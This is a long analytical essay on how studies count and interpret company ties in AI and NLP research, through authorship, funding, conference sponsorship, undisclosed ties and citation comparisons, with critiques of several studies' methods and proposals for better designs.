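When one company author is enough to count a paper, the share of papers counted also depends on team size. If 5% of researchers worked for companies and everyone picked co-authors at random, about 10% of two-author papers would have a company author, as would 23% of five-author papers and 34% of eight-author papers. Real researchers don't choose co-authors at random, so the true effect is smaller. But longer author lists still raise the share of papers counted, even if companies employ the same share of researchers,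 and this may explain some of the rise since 2018.

One alternative is to label a paper by the majority of its authors. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, drew 100 papers at random from the 829 in the main programme of EMNLP 2022 and labelled them by hand. They counted 44 as industrial when one company author was enough, and 23 when they went by the majority. They prefer the one-author rule because a single company author probably gives the whole team access to the company's resources. That is a good reason for using the rule to measure who had the computers, but a worse one for using it to measure who chose the topic, since the company author may be a summer intern.

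Fractional authorship requires no threshold. If two of five authors work for a company, the company gets credit for 0.4 of the paper. Adding up the fractions gives the companies' share of the field's output, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask how much research industry does. The method is less suited to measuring influence, because a company with one author on each of ten five-author papers gets credit for only two papers.

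### Which companies and which papers

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, used the same archive and also counted papers with at least one company author. They found one on 14% of papers in 2022, compared with Bosten and Kleinberg's 36%. Much of the gap probably comes from their list of companies, the 100 largest technology firms by market value on a New York Stock Exchange list. It leaves out private firms such as OpenAI, smaller start-ups, and businesses such as banks and carmakers that also publish on language. They also covered more venues than Bosten and Kleinberg, so the list can't explain the whole gap. A narrow list was reasonable because they wanted to measure the presence of Big Tech. The share they found rose as steeply as in any of the other studies, from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

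Comparing figures based on different lists of companies can mislead. Aitken and colleagues compare their 44% for EMNLP in 2022 with the 24% that Abdalla and colleagues found there for 2019–2021, and take the difference as confirming a rise. But the 24% covers only the 100 largest firms, while the 44% covers any for-profit business, which could account for much of the difference. A sample of 100 papers also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

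The same mismatch affects their main result. They checked how often the datasets, models and earlier best scores that the 100 papers relied on came from teams with a company author, and found a rate more than three times what they had expected. But their expected rate was the 13.3% of papers in the archive with an author from one of the 100 largest firms. Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for the same year, which uses a definition of "company" much closer to the study's own, is 36%. If that were the expected rate, even a share of 50% would be less than one and a half times as high. A simpler finding, which doesn't depend on a baseline, is that 87 of the 100 papers used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of data. Companies produce nearly all such models.

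The choice of papers matters as much as the choice of companies. Birhane and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and recorded the affiliations by hand. They found company authors on 24% of the papers from the earlier two years and 55% from the later two. They also quote an automated count by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, which covered all the papers at these conferences in 2019 and found company authors on 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS. The share among the most cited papers is therefore at least 20 percentage points higher. Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because they wanted to know what the field admires, and they do not present them as typical, so it is a mistake to quote the 55% as the share of all machine learning papers written with companies.

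Counts based on the ACL Anthology have a different weakness, because language researchers increasingly publish elsewhere. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tracked how 4,181 established NLP researchers divided their papers among the main language, machine learning and general AI venues. The language venues' share was close to 80% until 2020 and had fallen to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Newcomers are moving too. This makes it hard to interpret the decline in company papers that Bosten and Kleinberg find after 2022. Companies may have published less, or their researchers may have switched to NeurIPS sooner than academics did. The Anthology can't show which explanation is right, because it omits papers published at those other conferences.

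### Adding money and careers

A funding count includes a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements, usually a short paragraph at the end, name a company as funder. This includes papers that an affiliation count misses, such as one by a professor whose laboratory is funded by an Amazon grant and whose co-authors all work at universities.

Birhane and colleagues counted a paper as having company ties if it had either a company author or company funding. Compared with counting authors alone, this raised the share from 24% to 45% for 2008–09 and from 55% to 79% for 2018–19. More than half of the 2018–19 papers without a company author therefore acknowledged company money. Papers tied to companies only through funding made up 21% of the total in the earlier period and 24% in the later one, so nearly all the growth came from company employees appearing as authors. Companies were already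 funding a good deal of influential machine learning research in 2008, before the deep learning boom.

This count depends on what authors choose to acknowledge, and Abdalla and colleagues report that few NLP authors mention their funding or employment in the acknowledgments. They therefore also picked one author at random from each ACL 2022 paper and searched the web for that person's CV. They told these authors about the study and let them withdraw, which left 681 people. Of these, 30% worked for a company at the time. Among the professors with information online, 66% had received company funding at some point, and 74% of the students had held a company scholarship or internship.

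Companies had funded 72% of the American professors and 69% of the Chinese ones, but only 38% of the Europeans. The gap was much narrower among students, with 81% funded in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more willing to take company money or more dependent on it, though they note that a single conference is weak evidence. Internships may also be easier to get than grants.

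These percentages describe people, so they can't be compared with shares of papers. They also include ties from any year, so a small grant from 2009 counts as much as one from last year. The calculation leaves out authors who posted nothing about their funding, and nobody knows whether they had fewer ties or more. To test the method, another author repeated the search for 20 people. The two searches agreed 85% of the time on whether somebody had a company grant and 71% of the time on whether they had done an internship. When they disagreed, it was usually because one searcher had missed something the other found, which suggests that such searches tend to undercount ties.

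Computing power is the hardest kind of support to count. A company may lend processors, give cloud credits, or let a team use an unreleased model. Only some authors acknowledge this help, and even when they do, researchers counting company ties have to decide whether free computing is funding. There is a strong case for including it, because much of the argument about academic dependence on companies concerns computing power, but researchers who include it should report it separately from cash.

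### Counting conference sponsors

Companies also sponsor conferences. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) counts 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at 172 highly ranked conferences held between 2000 and 2024. Wang collected the sponsors' names by hand from conference websites and printed proceedings. The count includes firms described as sponsors, donors or patrons, but not those that only rented a stand, and subsidiaries are counted under their parent companies.

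Of the 172 conferences, 168 had a corporate sponsor at some point. The share with sponsors rose fastest between 2005 and 2009, from under half to over 70%, and the number of different sponsoring companies nearly doubled in the second half of the 2010s. CVPR, a computer vision conference, had more than 100 sponsors in 2017. Sponsorship fell somewhat between 2020 and 2024, possibly because many meetings moved online during the pandemic. Machine learning and computer vision gained many sponsors over the years, while theoretical computer science gained almost none. Wang warns that records from before 2005 are very hard to find, so part of the early growth may only reflect better records.

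*The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all among the ten most frequent sponsors of the top 25 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. A firm that gave $50,000 or more to the 2021 conference on human–computer interaction could claim 34 benefits. Top sponsors of such conferences can get private meeting rooms and access to lists of attendees interested in jobs.

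Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher with long experience of running conferences, objected in the comments that none of this shows that companies control research. He said the conferences he knew covered their core costs from registration fees and spent company money on things they could cut, such as student travel grants, so they would survive if the sponsors left. He also suggested that companies, by hiring so many professors, may have let academics set the agenda of their laboratories.

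His objection is a good one. Also, almost every leading conference has sponsors, so counting sponsorship as a company tie would leave almost no independent papers for comparison. Wang's data are better suited to showing where companies focus their attention, and Wang uses them mainly to rank conferences.

### Ties that papers leave out

A paper doesn't list a professor's past grants and collaborations under her name, and she may not mention them in the acknowledgements. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, developed a way to find such ties. Their numbers cover social media research and don't measure how common undisclosed ties are in AI, but AI researchers could copy the procedure.

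The researchers collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they recorded the years in which that person received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or published with one of their employees. They took this information from a publication database and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked each funding and employment tie by hand against a separate source. They counted an article as having a "disclosable tie" if any author had a connection within the period covered by the journal's rules on competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

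Only 8% of the articles had an author employed by one of the companies. A reader could have found a tie in 20% from the articles themselves, including their funding and competing-interest statements, while the search found ties in 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

This may not be concealment. The most common tie was a past collaboration, and a sociologist who once wrote a paper with somebody at Microsoft may not regard it as a competing interest. However, the mix of ties was much the same in articles that disclosed something as in those that did not. If authors were omitting only their collaborations, funding and jobs should have been more common among the disclosed ties.

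The ties were also concentrated. Half the articles had one, but only 21% of authors did, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. A small group of well-connected scientists can therefore account for the ties in a large share of a field's papers. Similarly, under a rule that requires only one company author, a single person can cause a whole team's paper to be counted.

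Bak-Coleman and colleagues then looked for ties among the articles' editors and reviewers. They identified academic editors for 167 articles. In total, 194 of the 295 articles had an author or editor with a known tie. Most reviewers were anonymous, so for the other 101 articles they estimated the chance that a reviewer had a tie. Forty-nine articles named some of their reviewers, 82 in total, and 29.9% of these reviewers had a recent tie.

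If every article had two reviewers, the chance that at least one had a tie is

1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 0.51.

So about 51 of the remaining 101 articles would have a tied reviewer. Adding these to the 194 gives 245 articles, or 83%. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with a 95% range of 74% to 85%.

The calculation assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as those who agreed to be named, that each article has two reviewers, and that one reviewer having ties doesn't affect the chance that the other does. It also assumes that articles by independent authors get the same kind of reviewers as the rest, which is doubtful if editors choose reviewers who work on similar topics. But changing these assumptions doesn't change the total much. If only 15% of reviewers had ties, the total would be about 75%, and with three reviewers per article at the original rate it would be about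 88%. Even if no reviewers had ties, it would be 66%.

The definition of a tie matters more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that no more than one article in five was independent of industry influence, but they counted people with connections. An article about X can fall among the other 80% because a reviewer who recommended rejecting it had published with a Google employee four years earlier. On the other hand, they could not see consulting work, shares or undisclosed gifts. When they compared editors' CVs with the public sources, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those sources. Their own statement of competing interests shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a tie. It mentions conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, and Microsoft's support for a research centre that two of them belong to.

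Bak-Coleman and colleagues also checked whether articles with company ties covered the same topics as independent ones. Grouping the articles by how many sources they cited in common produced five clusters. Articles on mental health, political behaviour and social networks had ties about as often as the whole collection. Ties were more common than expected in work on why people share misinformation, and rarer in work on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits the worry that companies prefer research on users' choices to research on their products' design, but it fits equally well with companies supporting people who already studied misinformation. The researchers say they can't tell which happened.

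Applying this method to AI and counting every co-author of the past few years would probably show that most active professors have company ties, because university and company researchers so often write machine learning papers together. Reporting funding, employment and collaboration separately would keep the result informative. Independent checks may also be difficult, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept their dataset private to avoid identifying individuals. Other researchers would have to rebuild it from the description.

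### What conferences ask authors to disclose

AI conferences have generally asked authors for less than these journals do. NeurIPS comes closest, having told authors since 2020 to declare the work's funding and their related outside financial interests in the final version of accepted papers. ICML's 2025 template describes thanks to funding agencies and corporate sponsors as typical of acknowledgements, which is a custom rather than a declaration of interests. Bosten and Kleinberg reported in early 2025 that ACL's code of ethics contained no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors. They found this odd because the same researchers have to make such statements when they publish in journals. Organisers revise their instructions every year, so anyone planning a count needs to look up the rules for each year it covers.

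Different disclosure rules affect the counts. If NeurIPS papers show more company funding than ACL papers, the reason may be that NeurIPS asks authors to disclose it. A funding count that starts before 2020 may also jump that year because of the change in disclosure rules, even if funding stayed the same.

Several researchers who have counted company ties want stricter disclosure rules. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a statement or a tick box at submission. Aitken and colleagues want authors to list all their funding, and the ACL Anthology to mark each paper as publicly or privately funded. Abdalla and colleagues go further and propose a central database of researchers' dealings with companies. Results from social media research support the database, because all the journals studied had disclosure rules, yet fewer than half of the articles with ties disclosed them. A tick box would probably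 be better than no rule, but it would still rely on authors remembering their ties and agreeing about which ones matter.

### One paper under every rule

Suppose a paper has five authors. Two work for a company, two work only at a university, and the fifth is a professor at the same university who also works part-time at the company. A public grant paid for the research, and the company donated the computing power.

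| Rule | Does the paper count as industrial? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company author (Bosten and Kleinberg) | Yes | Nothing else, since two authors are company employees |
| Company authors only | No | Nothing else, since two authors have no company post |
| Majority of authors (Aitken and colleagues' alternative) | No, with two of five | Yes, with three of five, if the professor counts as a company author |
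| At least one author from the 100 largest listed technology firms (Abdalla and colleagues) | Yes for Microsoft, no for OpenAI | The size and legal form of the company |
| Fractional authorship | 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 of a paper | Whether the professor's share goes to the university, to both or to the company |
| Company named as funder | No, on the public grant alone | Yes, if donated computing counts and the authors acknowledge it |
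| Company author or company funding (Birhane and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing else, since the authors are enough |
| Recent tie of any author (Bak-Coleman and colleagues) | Yes | Whether the company is on the list of firms searched |
| Corporate sponsor (Wang) | Not applicable | The rule classifies the conference and not the paper |

Now suppose the three university authors write a follow-up the next year. The company again lends the processors, but nobody mentions it. The public grant pays for everything else, and the professor lists only her university. The paper would count as academic under every rule based on affiliations or acknowledgements, even though the work continues a company project, runs on the company's machines and is led by someone on its payroll. Only a search of past ties would find the connection. The earlier joint paper would reveal it even if the professor kept her company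 post secret.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If one of the two university authors takes a job at a bank after finishing the work and lists the bank as her employer on the printed paper, the follow-up counts as industrial under the first rule in the table, even though the bank had nothing to do with it.

### From a company author to a conflict of interest

Bosten and Kleinberg say every paper with a company author has a conflict of interest, and report that one in three recent NLP papers has such a conflict. They reason that an academic's second post at a company is by definition an interest that tends to make their judgement less reliable.

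That does not follow, because the definition requires an interest that bears on the judgement in question, and a company post supplies one only if the company has something to gain or lose from the result. Readers rely on the judgement of a bank engineer who publishes a method for parsing Estonian verbs, but it is hard to see how the result could matter to the bank. OpenAI does have something to gain when its employee reports that its model beats Google's. Both papers count equally. The count also includes papers whose company authors hold no academic post, although the inference was about academics with two employers.

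Counting company ties broadly has some merit. An employer can affect a paper even when it has no product at stake, because it decides on promotions and may review the text before publication, as Google did with papers on sensitive topics. Outsiders often can't tell what a company cares about, and a broad rule at least avoids having to guess. Bosten and Kleinberg acknowledge that other definitions are plausible.

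But the rule also misses conflicts of interest, because it doesn't count a paper by a professor who consults for a company, owns its shares or hopes to work there, unless a co-author lists a company as their employer. Since the rule errs in both directions, 27.65% could be higher or lower than the true share of papers with conflicts. It is still a reasonably good measure of how often company employees help write NLP papers.

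Researchers could get a closer measure of conflicts of interest by having two readers separately judge, for a sample of papers, whether the main result could help or harm a company with which an author has a tie. This would exclude the paper on Estonian verbs but keep the comparison of OpenAI's model with Google's. The readers would sometimes disagree, and the rate of disagreement would be worth publishing too.

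Bosten and Kleinberg's proposed disclosure statement would also help most with papers that look entirely academic and least with the papers they counted, which already print the company's name on the first page.

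## Whether company ties change research

Counting company ties can't show whether the papers would have been different without them. To find out, researchers have mostly compared citations, because databases record them for millions of papers. AI papers with company ties attract more citations on average, but the reason is much less clear. Hardly anyone has tested whether the ties change what AI papers conclude, which is what critics worry about most.

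### Company money and citations

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a commercial database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. These papers and the literature linked to them by citations named 78,333 funders. One person looked up the roughly 4,200 most frequent names and marked a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit. Merging variants such as "AWS" and "Amazon Research" left 216 companies, and software then searched for their names among the rarer funders. Despite the paper's title, the industry group includes companies of any size.

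The share of papers funded by industry rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These shares look low, given that Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on more than a third of recent language papers, probably partly because company employees don't thank their employer for a grant. A paper written entirely at Google can therefore be counted as unfunded. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding data as a lower bound. Their count also omits NeurIPS, which asks authors to declare their funding, because the conference was missing from the version of Scopus they used.

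| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The h5-index in the last column is the largest number h such that h of the group's papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers have an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of them have at least 570 citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divide each group's h5-index by the number of papers in the group and report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones.

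That comparison is unfair to the larger groups. To begin with, each group has its own pass mark. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Dividing an h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups, even if all the groups are equally good. Suppose the number of papers with at least c citations is kN/c, where N is the size of the group and k is the same for every group. The h-index is the point at which this number equals c itself, so

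h = kN/h, which gives h = √(kN) and h/N = √(k/N).

If the percentage of "high-impact" papers falls with the square root of a group's size, a group a quarter of the size would have twice the percentage. The group with other funding is 5.2 times as large as the industry group, so size alone would give the industry group an advantage of √5.2, or about 2.3 times. Gnewuch and Ruas observed an advantage of about 3.3 times, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.5 that size doesn't explain. The square root depends on an assumption about how citations are distributed. If highly cited papers were rarer, with their number falling as the square of the citation count, size alone would account for a factor of 3.0.

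The medians are better to quote because they don't have this problem. The median industry-funded paper has 86 citations, about twice the median of 44 for papers with other funding.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding explains 13.3% of the variance, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%. They attribute the result to Levene's test, which compares how widely groups are spread and doesn't produce a correlation. A share this small is compatible with one group's median citation count being twice the other's, because citations vary so much within each group.

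### Preference and insularity

To see whether AI researchers favour industry-funded work, Gnewuch and Ruas propose a Citation Preference Ratio. It divides the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if its share of citations matched its share of papers. If companies funded 10% of papers and those papers received 12% of citations, the ratio would be 1.2. The ratio for industry-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had an even higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of ten citations unless the two calculations cover different papers.

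Their measure of insularity is the share of references in industry-funded papers that go to other industry-funded papers, minus the average of the same share across all three groups. The result is about two percentage points. Because the average includes the industry group itself, the gap between that group and the other two is larger, at about three points.

The paper's title refers to "greater insularity", but by this measure the other two groups favour their own papers more than the industry group does. This comparison is also imperfect, because the difference in percentage points can be much larger for a group that accounts for half of all papers than for one that accounts for a tenth. In 2022 about 15% of the references in industry-funded papers went to other industry-funded papers. If the other groups' share of references to industry-funded papers was about three points lower, authors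 with company funding cited each other's work about a quarter more often than outsiders did. Language researchers probably favour one another's papers by much more, and their field isn't regarded as an echo chamber.

The remaining differences are small. References in industry-funded papers are 4.8 years old on average, about three months newer than those in unfunded papers. In industry-funded papers, 77% of references are to their ten most cited fields, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers.

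None of these comparisons controls for topic or author reputation. Papers with public or charitable funding have more than four times the median citations of unfunded papers, but few people would take this as evidence that public funders such as the German Research Foundation have captured the field. Funders of every kind give money to researchers whose work already looks promising.

### A few famous papers

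*Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) classifies papers by their authors' employers instead of by funding. It covers AI papers published in journals and at conferences since 2012, about 72,000 by academics alone, 1,500 by company researchers alone and 3,800 by both. The company papers averaged 83.6 citations, the joint papers 70 and the academic papers about 17.

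A few famous papers can produce averages like these. The Google paper that introduced BERT had more than 15,000 citations. When Färber and Tampakis removed Google's papers, the company average halved to 41.3, and when they removed the three companies with the most papers, it fell to 24.3. The medians were much closer, at 5 for company papers excluding Google's and 3 for academic papers.

To limit the effect of the famous papers, they also ranked each paper from 1 (the bottom half by citations) to 6 (the top 1%) and averaged the ranks. A random selection would score 1.91. Joint papers scored highest at 2.67, and company papers scored 2.34.

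Their sample from five leading conferences is more revealing, because those papers had all passed similar review. Company papers there again averaged more than three times as many citations as academic papers, but the median was 5 for both groups and 8 for joint papers. The whole difference between the company and academic averages came from the most cited papers. This seems to reflect a few laboratories producing very influential work more than a general benefit of working for a company.

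Färber and Tampakis repeated the analysis for electrical engineering and found no company advantage. Company papers had 7.4 citations on average and academic papers 8.3. Whatever helps company authors in AI therefore doesn't help them in every field, which counts against explanations such as a famous employer's name or a good press office. Joint papers were cited slightly more in electrical engineering too, perhaps because two institutions have more colleagues who might cite the work.

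The timing of the gap also suggests a cause particular to recent AI. The three groups had nearly identical citation averages for papers from 2012, the year deep learning took off in image recognition. For papers from 2015, company papers averaged about 300 citations and academic papers 21. Färber and Tampakis suggest that companies hired the best people and had more computing power and better data. They add that company papers are probably of higher quality if they are no less sound or original than others. But researchers also cite papers for the tools they use, so the many citations of the PyTorch paper, for instance, don't show how good Meta's other research is.

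### The spread of ideas

A researcher can cite a paper without using its ideas. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how ideas pass from one paper to the next. They extracted noun phrases from the abstracts of about 166,000 AI papers and treated each phrase as a possible "meme", in the original sense of an idea that spreads by copying.

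They calculated each phrase's meme score from two proportions. The sticking factor is the share of papers using the phrase among those that cite at least one paper with it. The sparking factor is the share using the phrase among papers that cite no such paper. Suppose 200 papers cite a paper whose abstract mentions "dropout", a training technique, and 50 of them mention it too, so the sticking factor is 0.25. If only ten of 10,000 other papers mention dropout, the sparking factor is 0.001. A high ratio of sticking to sparking suggests that authors picked up the phrase from papers they cited. The meme score is this ratio multiplied by how common the phrase is.

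Medical terms were the largest category, with 70 of the 251 highest-scoring phrases. That supports the view that much of AI research is ordinary applied work. The list also included generic words such as "paper" and "results", so it warrants some caution.

Giziński and colleagues then recalculated the sticking factor separately for citations to papers from universities, large technology companies ("Big Tech"), and companies in general. Across all phrases, they found no significant difference among the three groups. But when they compared the same phrase across groups, it stuck best if the cited paper came from Big Tech and worst if it came from a university. They conclude that talk of Big Tech dominating AI research is oversimplified.

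The comparison of identical phrases is closer to what critics of the companies have in mind, and the result supports them, but it has other possible explanations. Researchers who cite Google's paper on BERT are probably using BERT, but they may have a different reason to cite a university paper that tested BERT alongside six other models. The formula also doesn't exclude a company's citations of its own earlier work.

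Nearly 98% of the papers were purely academic and about 0.5% purely from Big Tech, so the Big Tech factor for many phrases is based on only a few citations. In the comparison across all phrases, Giziński and colleagues used only factors above zero. If they did the same when they compared identical phrases, this would have inflated the results for small groups. For example, if authors copy a phrase 10% of the time and only five papers cite it, the factor will be zero in 59% of cases, and the remaining cases will average 24%. With 100 citing papers, almost no cases are excluded and the average stays at 10%.

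The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the current dispute. The method would suit that dispute well, since researchers could use it to check whether papers are more likely to reuse phrases like "AGI" and "alignment" when the paper they cite comes from a company.

### Influence without instructions

Citation data can't show why researchers chose a project. For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (2024), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in 2022 and 2023. The interviewees belonged to six university research networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia.

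In their account, companies rarely need to tell anyone what to study. National funders and universities reward research with "impact", which in practice means applied work with partners outside the university. Promotion can depend on arranging such partnerships. Many academics have insecure jobs and expect to move between universities and companies, so they maintain their contacts. One interviewee from the humanities said that following their own interests would have led to a more traditional career. Another described humanities scholars rebranding themselves as AI ethics researchers because there was money for it.

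Several interviewees had changed their research agendas to match what companies wanted. Others only reframed work they were already doing so that it appeared to fit. Counting topics would not distinguish the two groups, because both now fill their abstracts with terms that companies favor. Some interviewees worried about the opposite of capture, that companies would lose interest in their field and move their funding elsewhere.

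Berman and colleagues also argue that academics have absorbed the companies' commercial aims. Interviewees described good research as having "scale" and "generalisability", meaning that many people in many settings would use their models, algorithms or datasets. This resembles the way a technology firm makes money from one platform in many markets.

The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence about where the aims came from. Mathematicians and computer scientists valued general results long before Google existed, and a medical researcher could want hospitals everywhere to use her diagnostic tool without any influence from Amazon. The interviews have no comparison group, such as academics from the 1980s or from a field with few companies. The networks also exist partly to bring universities and companies together, so their members probably deal with companies more than most academics do.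 The interviews are most useful for showing how influence could work without orders or dishonesty, and that a good deal of the pressure comes from governments and universities.

### The funding effect in medicine

Medicine has much stronger evidence that sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of medical research, combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device were 27% more likely to report favourable results on how well it worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 60 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often.

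Standard checks on trial quality did not explain the difference, so careless work probably isn't the cause. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other possible causes that the reviewers considered, including how the sponsor frames the question, which results it reports and what "spin" it puts on the conclusions. A sponsor can also choose a weak competitor for comparison. The resulting paper then misleads doctors who would have prescribed something better, even though every number in it is correct. Companies also try not to pay for large trials of drugs they expect to fail, which may be a more innocent cause of the difference.

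Researchers can measure this in medicine because trials are unusually easy to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials within an area are often similar enough to combine. Trials that compare rival products are especially informative, because when different manufacturers fund comparisons of the same drugs, researchers can check whether the winner changes with the sponsor. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* assembled 192 trials of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. Disclosure was incomplete even in these trials, as only 20 of the 95 with declared company funding described the sponsor's role.

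Researchers can't apply the same procedure to most AI papers. In a drug trial, the sponsor has a product and wants a particular result. A typical machine learning paper proposes a new method and reports that it beats earlier ones, whoever paid for the work. If nearly every paper favours its own method, company funding can't raise that rate much. Many papers with company ties don't test a product, like the bank engineer's work on Estonian verbs. AI models also go out of date before dozens of independent groups have tested them in the same way. And AI has no equivalent of the registers of planned trials, which let outsiders see which results never appeared.

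It is also unclear how far the medical finding extends. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that the Cochrane evidence concerns clinical trials and that much less is known about basic research. A lot of AI research is more like basic research than like clinical trials.

The statin design could still work for one part of AI. Many papers compare models from rival companies on the same benchmark. Researchers could collect those that tested, for example, a particular version of Gemini against a particular version of GPT, and check whether authors with ties to Google rank Gemini higher than authors with ties to OpenAI or to neither. Readers would have to record which model won without knowing who wrote each paper. Such a study could show whether ties affect claims about products, but not whether they affect the choice of topics or statements on AGI that no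 experiment in the paper tests.

### Selection, resources, quality and influence

A difference between papers with and without company ties has four main explanations. Suppose a professor's company-funded paper on language models gets 200 citations and a colleague's unfunded one gets 20.

- **Selection:** the company chose her because she was already good, or already worked on a popular subject. She would have had the 200 citations anyway.
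- **Resources:** she needed the company's processors or data to do the work. The same equipment from a public laboratory would have served as well.
- **Quality:** hers is simply the better paper. This may itself be a result of selection or resources, or of help from the company's engineers.
- **Influence:** the company's interests changed which question she asked, how she tested it or what she reported.

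Of the four explanations, only influence is capture in the strict sense. The most useful way to detect it is to compare researchers who have company support with researchers who get equal support from someone with no stake in the result. Citation studies usually compare company-funded researchers with unfunded colleagues, which can't separate the four explanations.

It is also hard to tell whether companies have changed which topics researchers study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies that found AI research has concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, particularly when companies take part. Färber and Tampakis matched papers' keywords to a standard list and found that companies were most active in computer vision, language and machine learning, about average in AI ethics, and nearly absent from theoretical foundations and distributed AI. Companies may have pulled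 the field towards deep learning, or companies and universities may both have adopted it because it worked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not separate these two kinds of explanation for social media research either.

Selection can be harmful. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can support researchers whose honest work happens to suit them. The money helps those researchers publish more, win promotion and gain prestige for their approach. Tobacco companies did this when they promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The balance of a field can shift this way without any scientist changing her mind. A study that follows individuals would find no effect on any of them, and so could miss the companies' influence on the field.

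### Following researchers into companies

One way to deal with selection is to compare the same researchers before and after they join a company. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) does this using the affiliations on some 786,000 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020.

1. They followed researchers whose publications covered at least five years and noted when somebody's affiliation changed from a university to a company. About 10% made such a move.
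2. For each mover they looked for a similar researcher who stayed in academia, with the same main field, gender and length of record and a similar number of papers and citations a year.
3. They gave the stayer an artificial moving date at the same point in his or her career.
4. They compared how citations changed for the two people after that date.

The last step is called difference-in-differences. If a mover goes from 20 citations a year to 35 while her match, who stayed, goes from 20 to 28, the estimated effect of moving is 15 minus 8, or 7 citations a year. The match's change serves as an estimate of how much the mover's citations would have changed if she had stayed.

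Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who moved from academia to industry gained citations at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Researchers with more citations, and those in deep learning, were also more likely to move. Some of the citation advantage that company researchers show in simple comparisons is therefore due to who moves to companies.

The strongest recent result comes from a version of the same project that Jurowetzki and colleagues published in 2025, covering 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, summarises the finding that researchers' work became less cited, less novel and less disruptive as they spent more time in industry. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on.

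This seems to contradict a 2024 study summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), which found that papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both can be right, because one study compares teams and the other follows individuals. If companies hire the most original people, their teams will produce more original papers than university teams do, even if each person becomes somewhat less original after joining.

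Researchers who move to companies may lose citations because the companies keep their best work secret, which would be a loss to science but not a bias in what they publish. The matching in studies of these movers also can't account for things that bibliographic data omit, such as boredom with academic research or a half-finished idea that a company wanted. More importantly, these studies cover people who become company employees, while the dispute about academic capture is mainly about professors who take company grants but keep their jobs, and who have more freedom. Researchers could use the same method to compare professors' topics and conclusions, rather than their citations, before and after their first company grant.

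### Matched papers and sudden changes

Another design compares papers instead of people. Jurgens matched similar papers across venues to test whether a language paper gains citations by appearing at a general machine learning conference, since nobody can publish the same paper in two places as an experiment. To study company ties, one would match papers on topic, year, conference, number of authors and the authors' earlier citations, so that the remaining difference is the tie.

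The variables used to match papers determine which explanation a study can test. If both papers in each pair used the same amount of computing, the comparison removes the effect of resources, and any remaining difference is more likely to reflect company influence. Without matching on computing, the difference would combine the effects of resources and influence. Matching on topic makes it impossible to see whether companies change what researchers study. A careful study would report results for several sets of matching variables, but a company could still have picked one of two apparently similar authors for a reason the data don't show.

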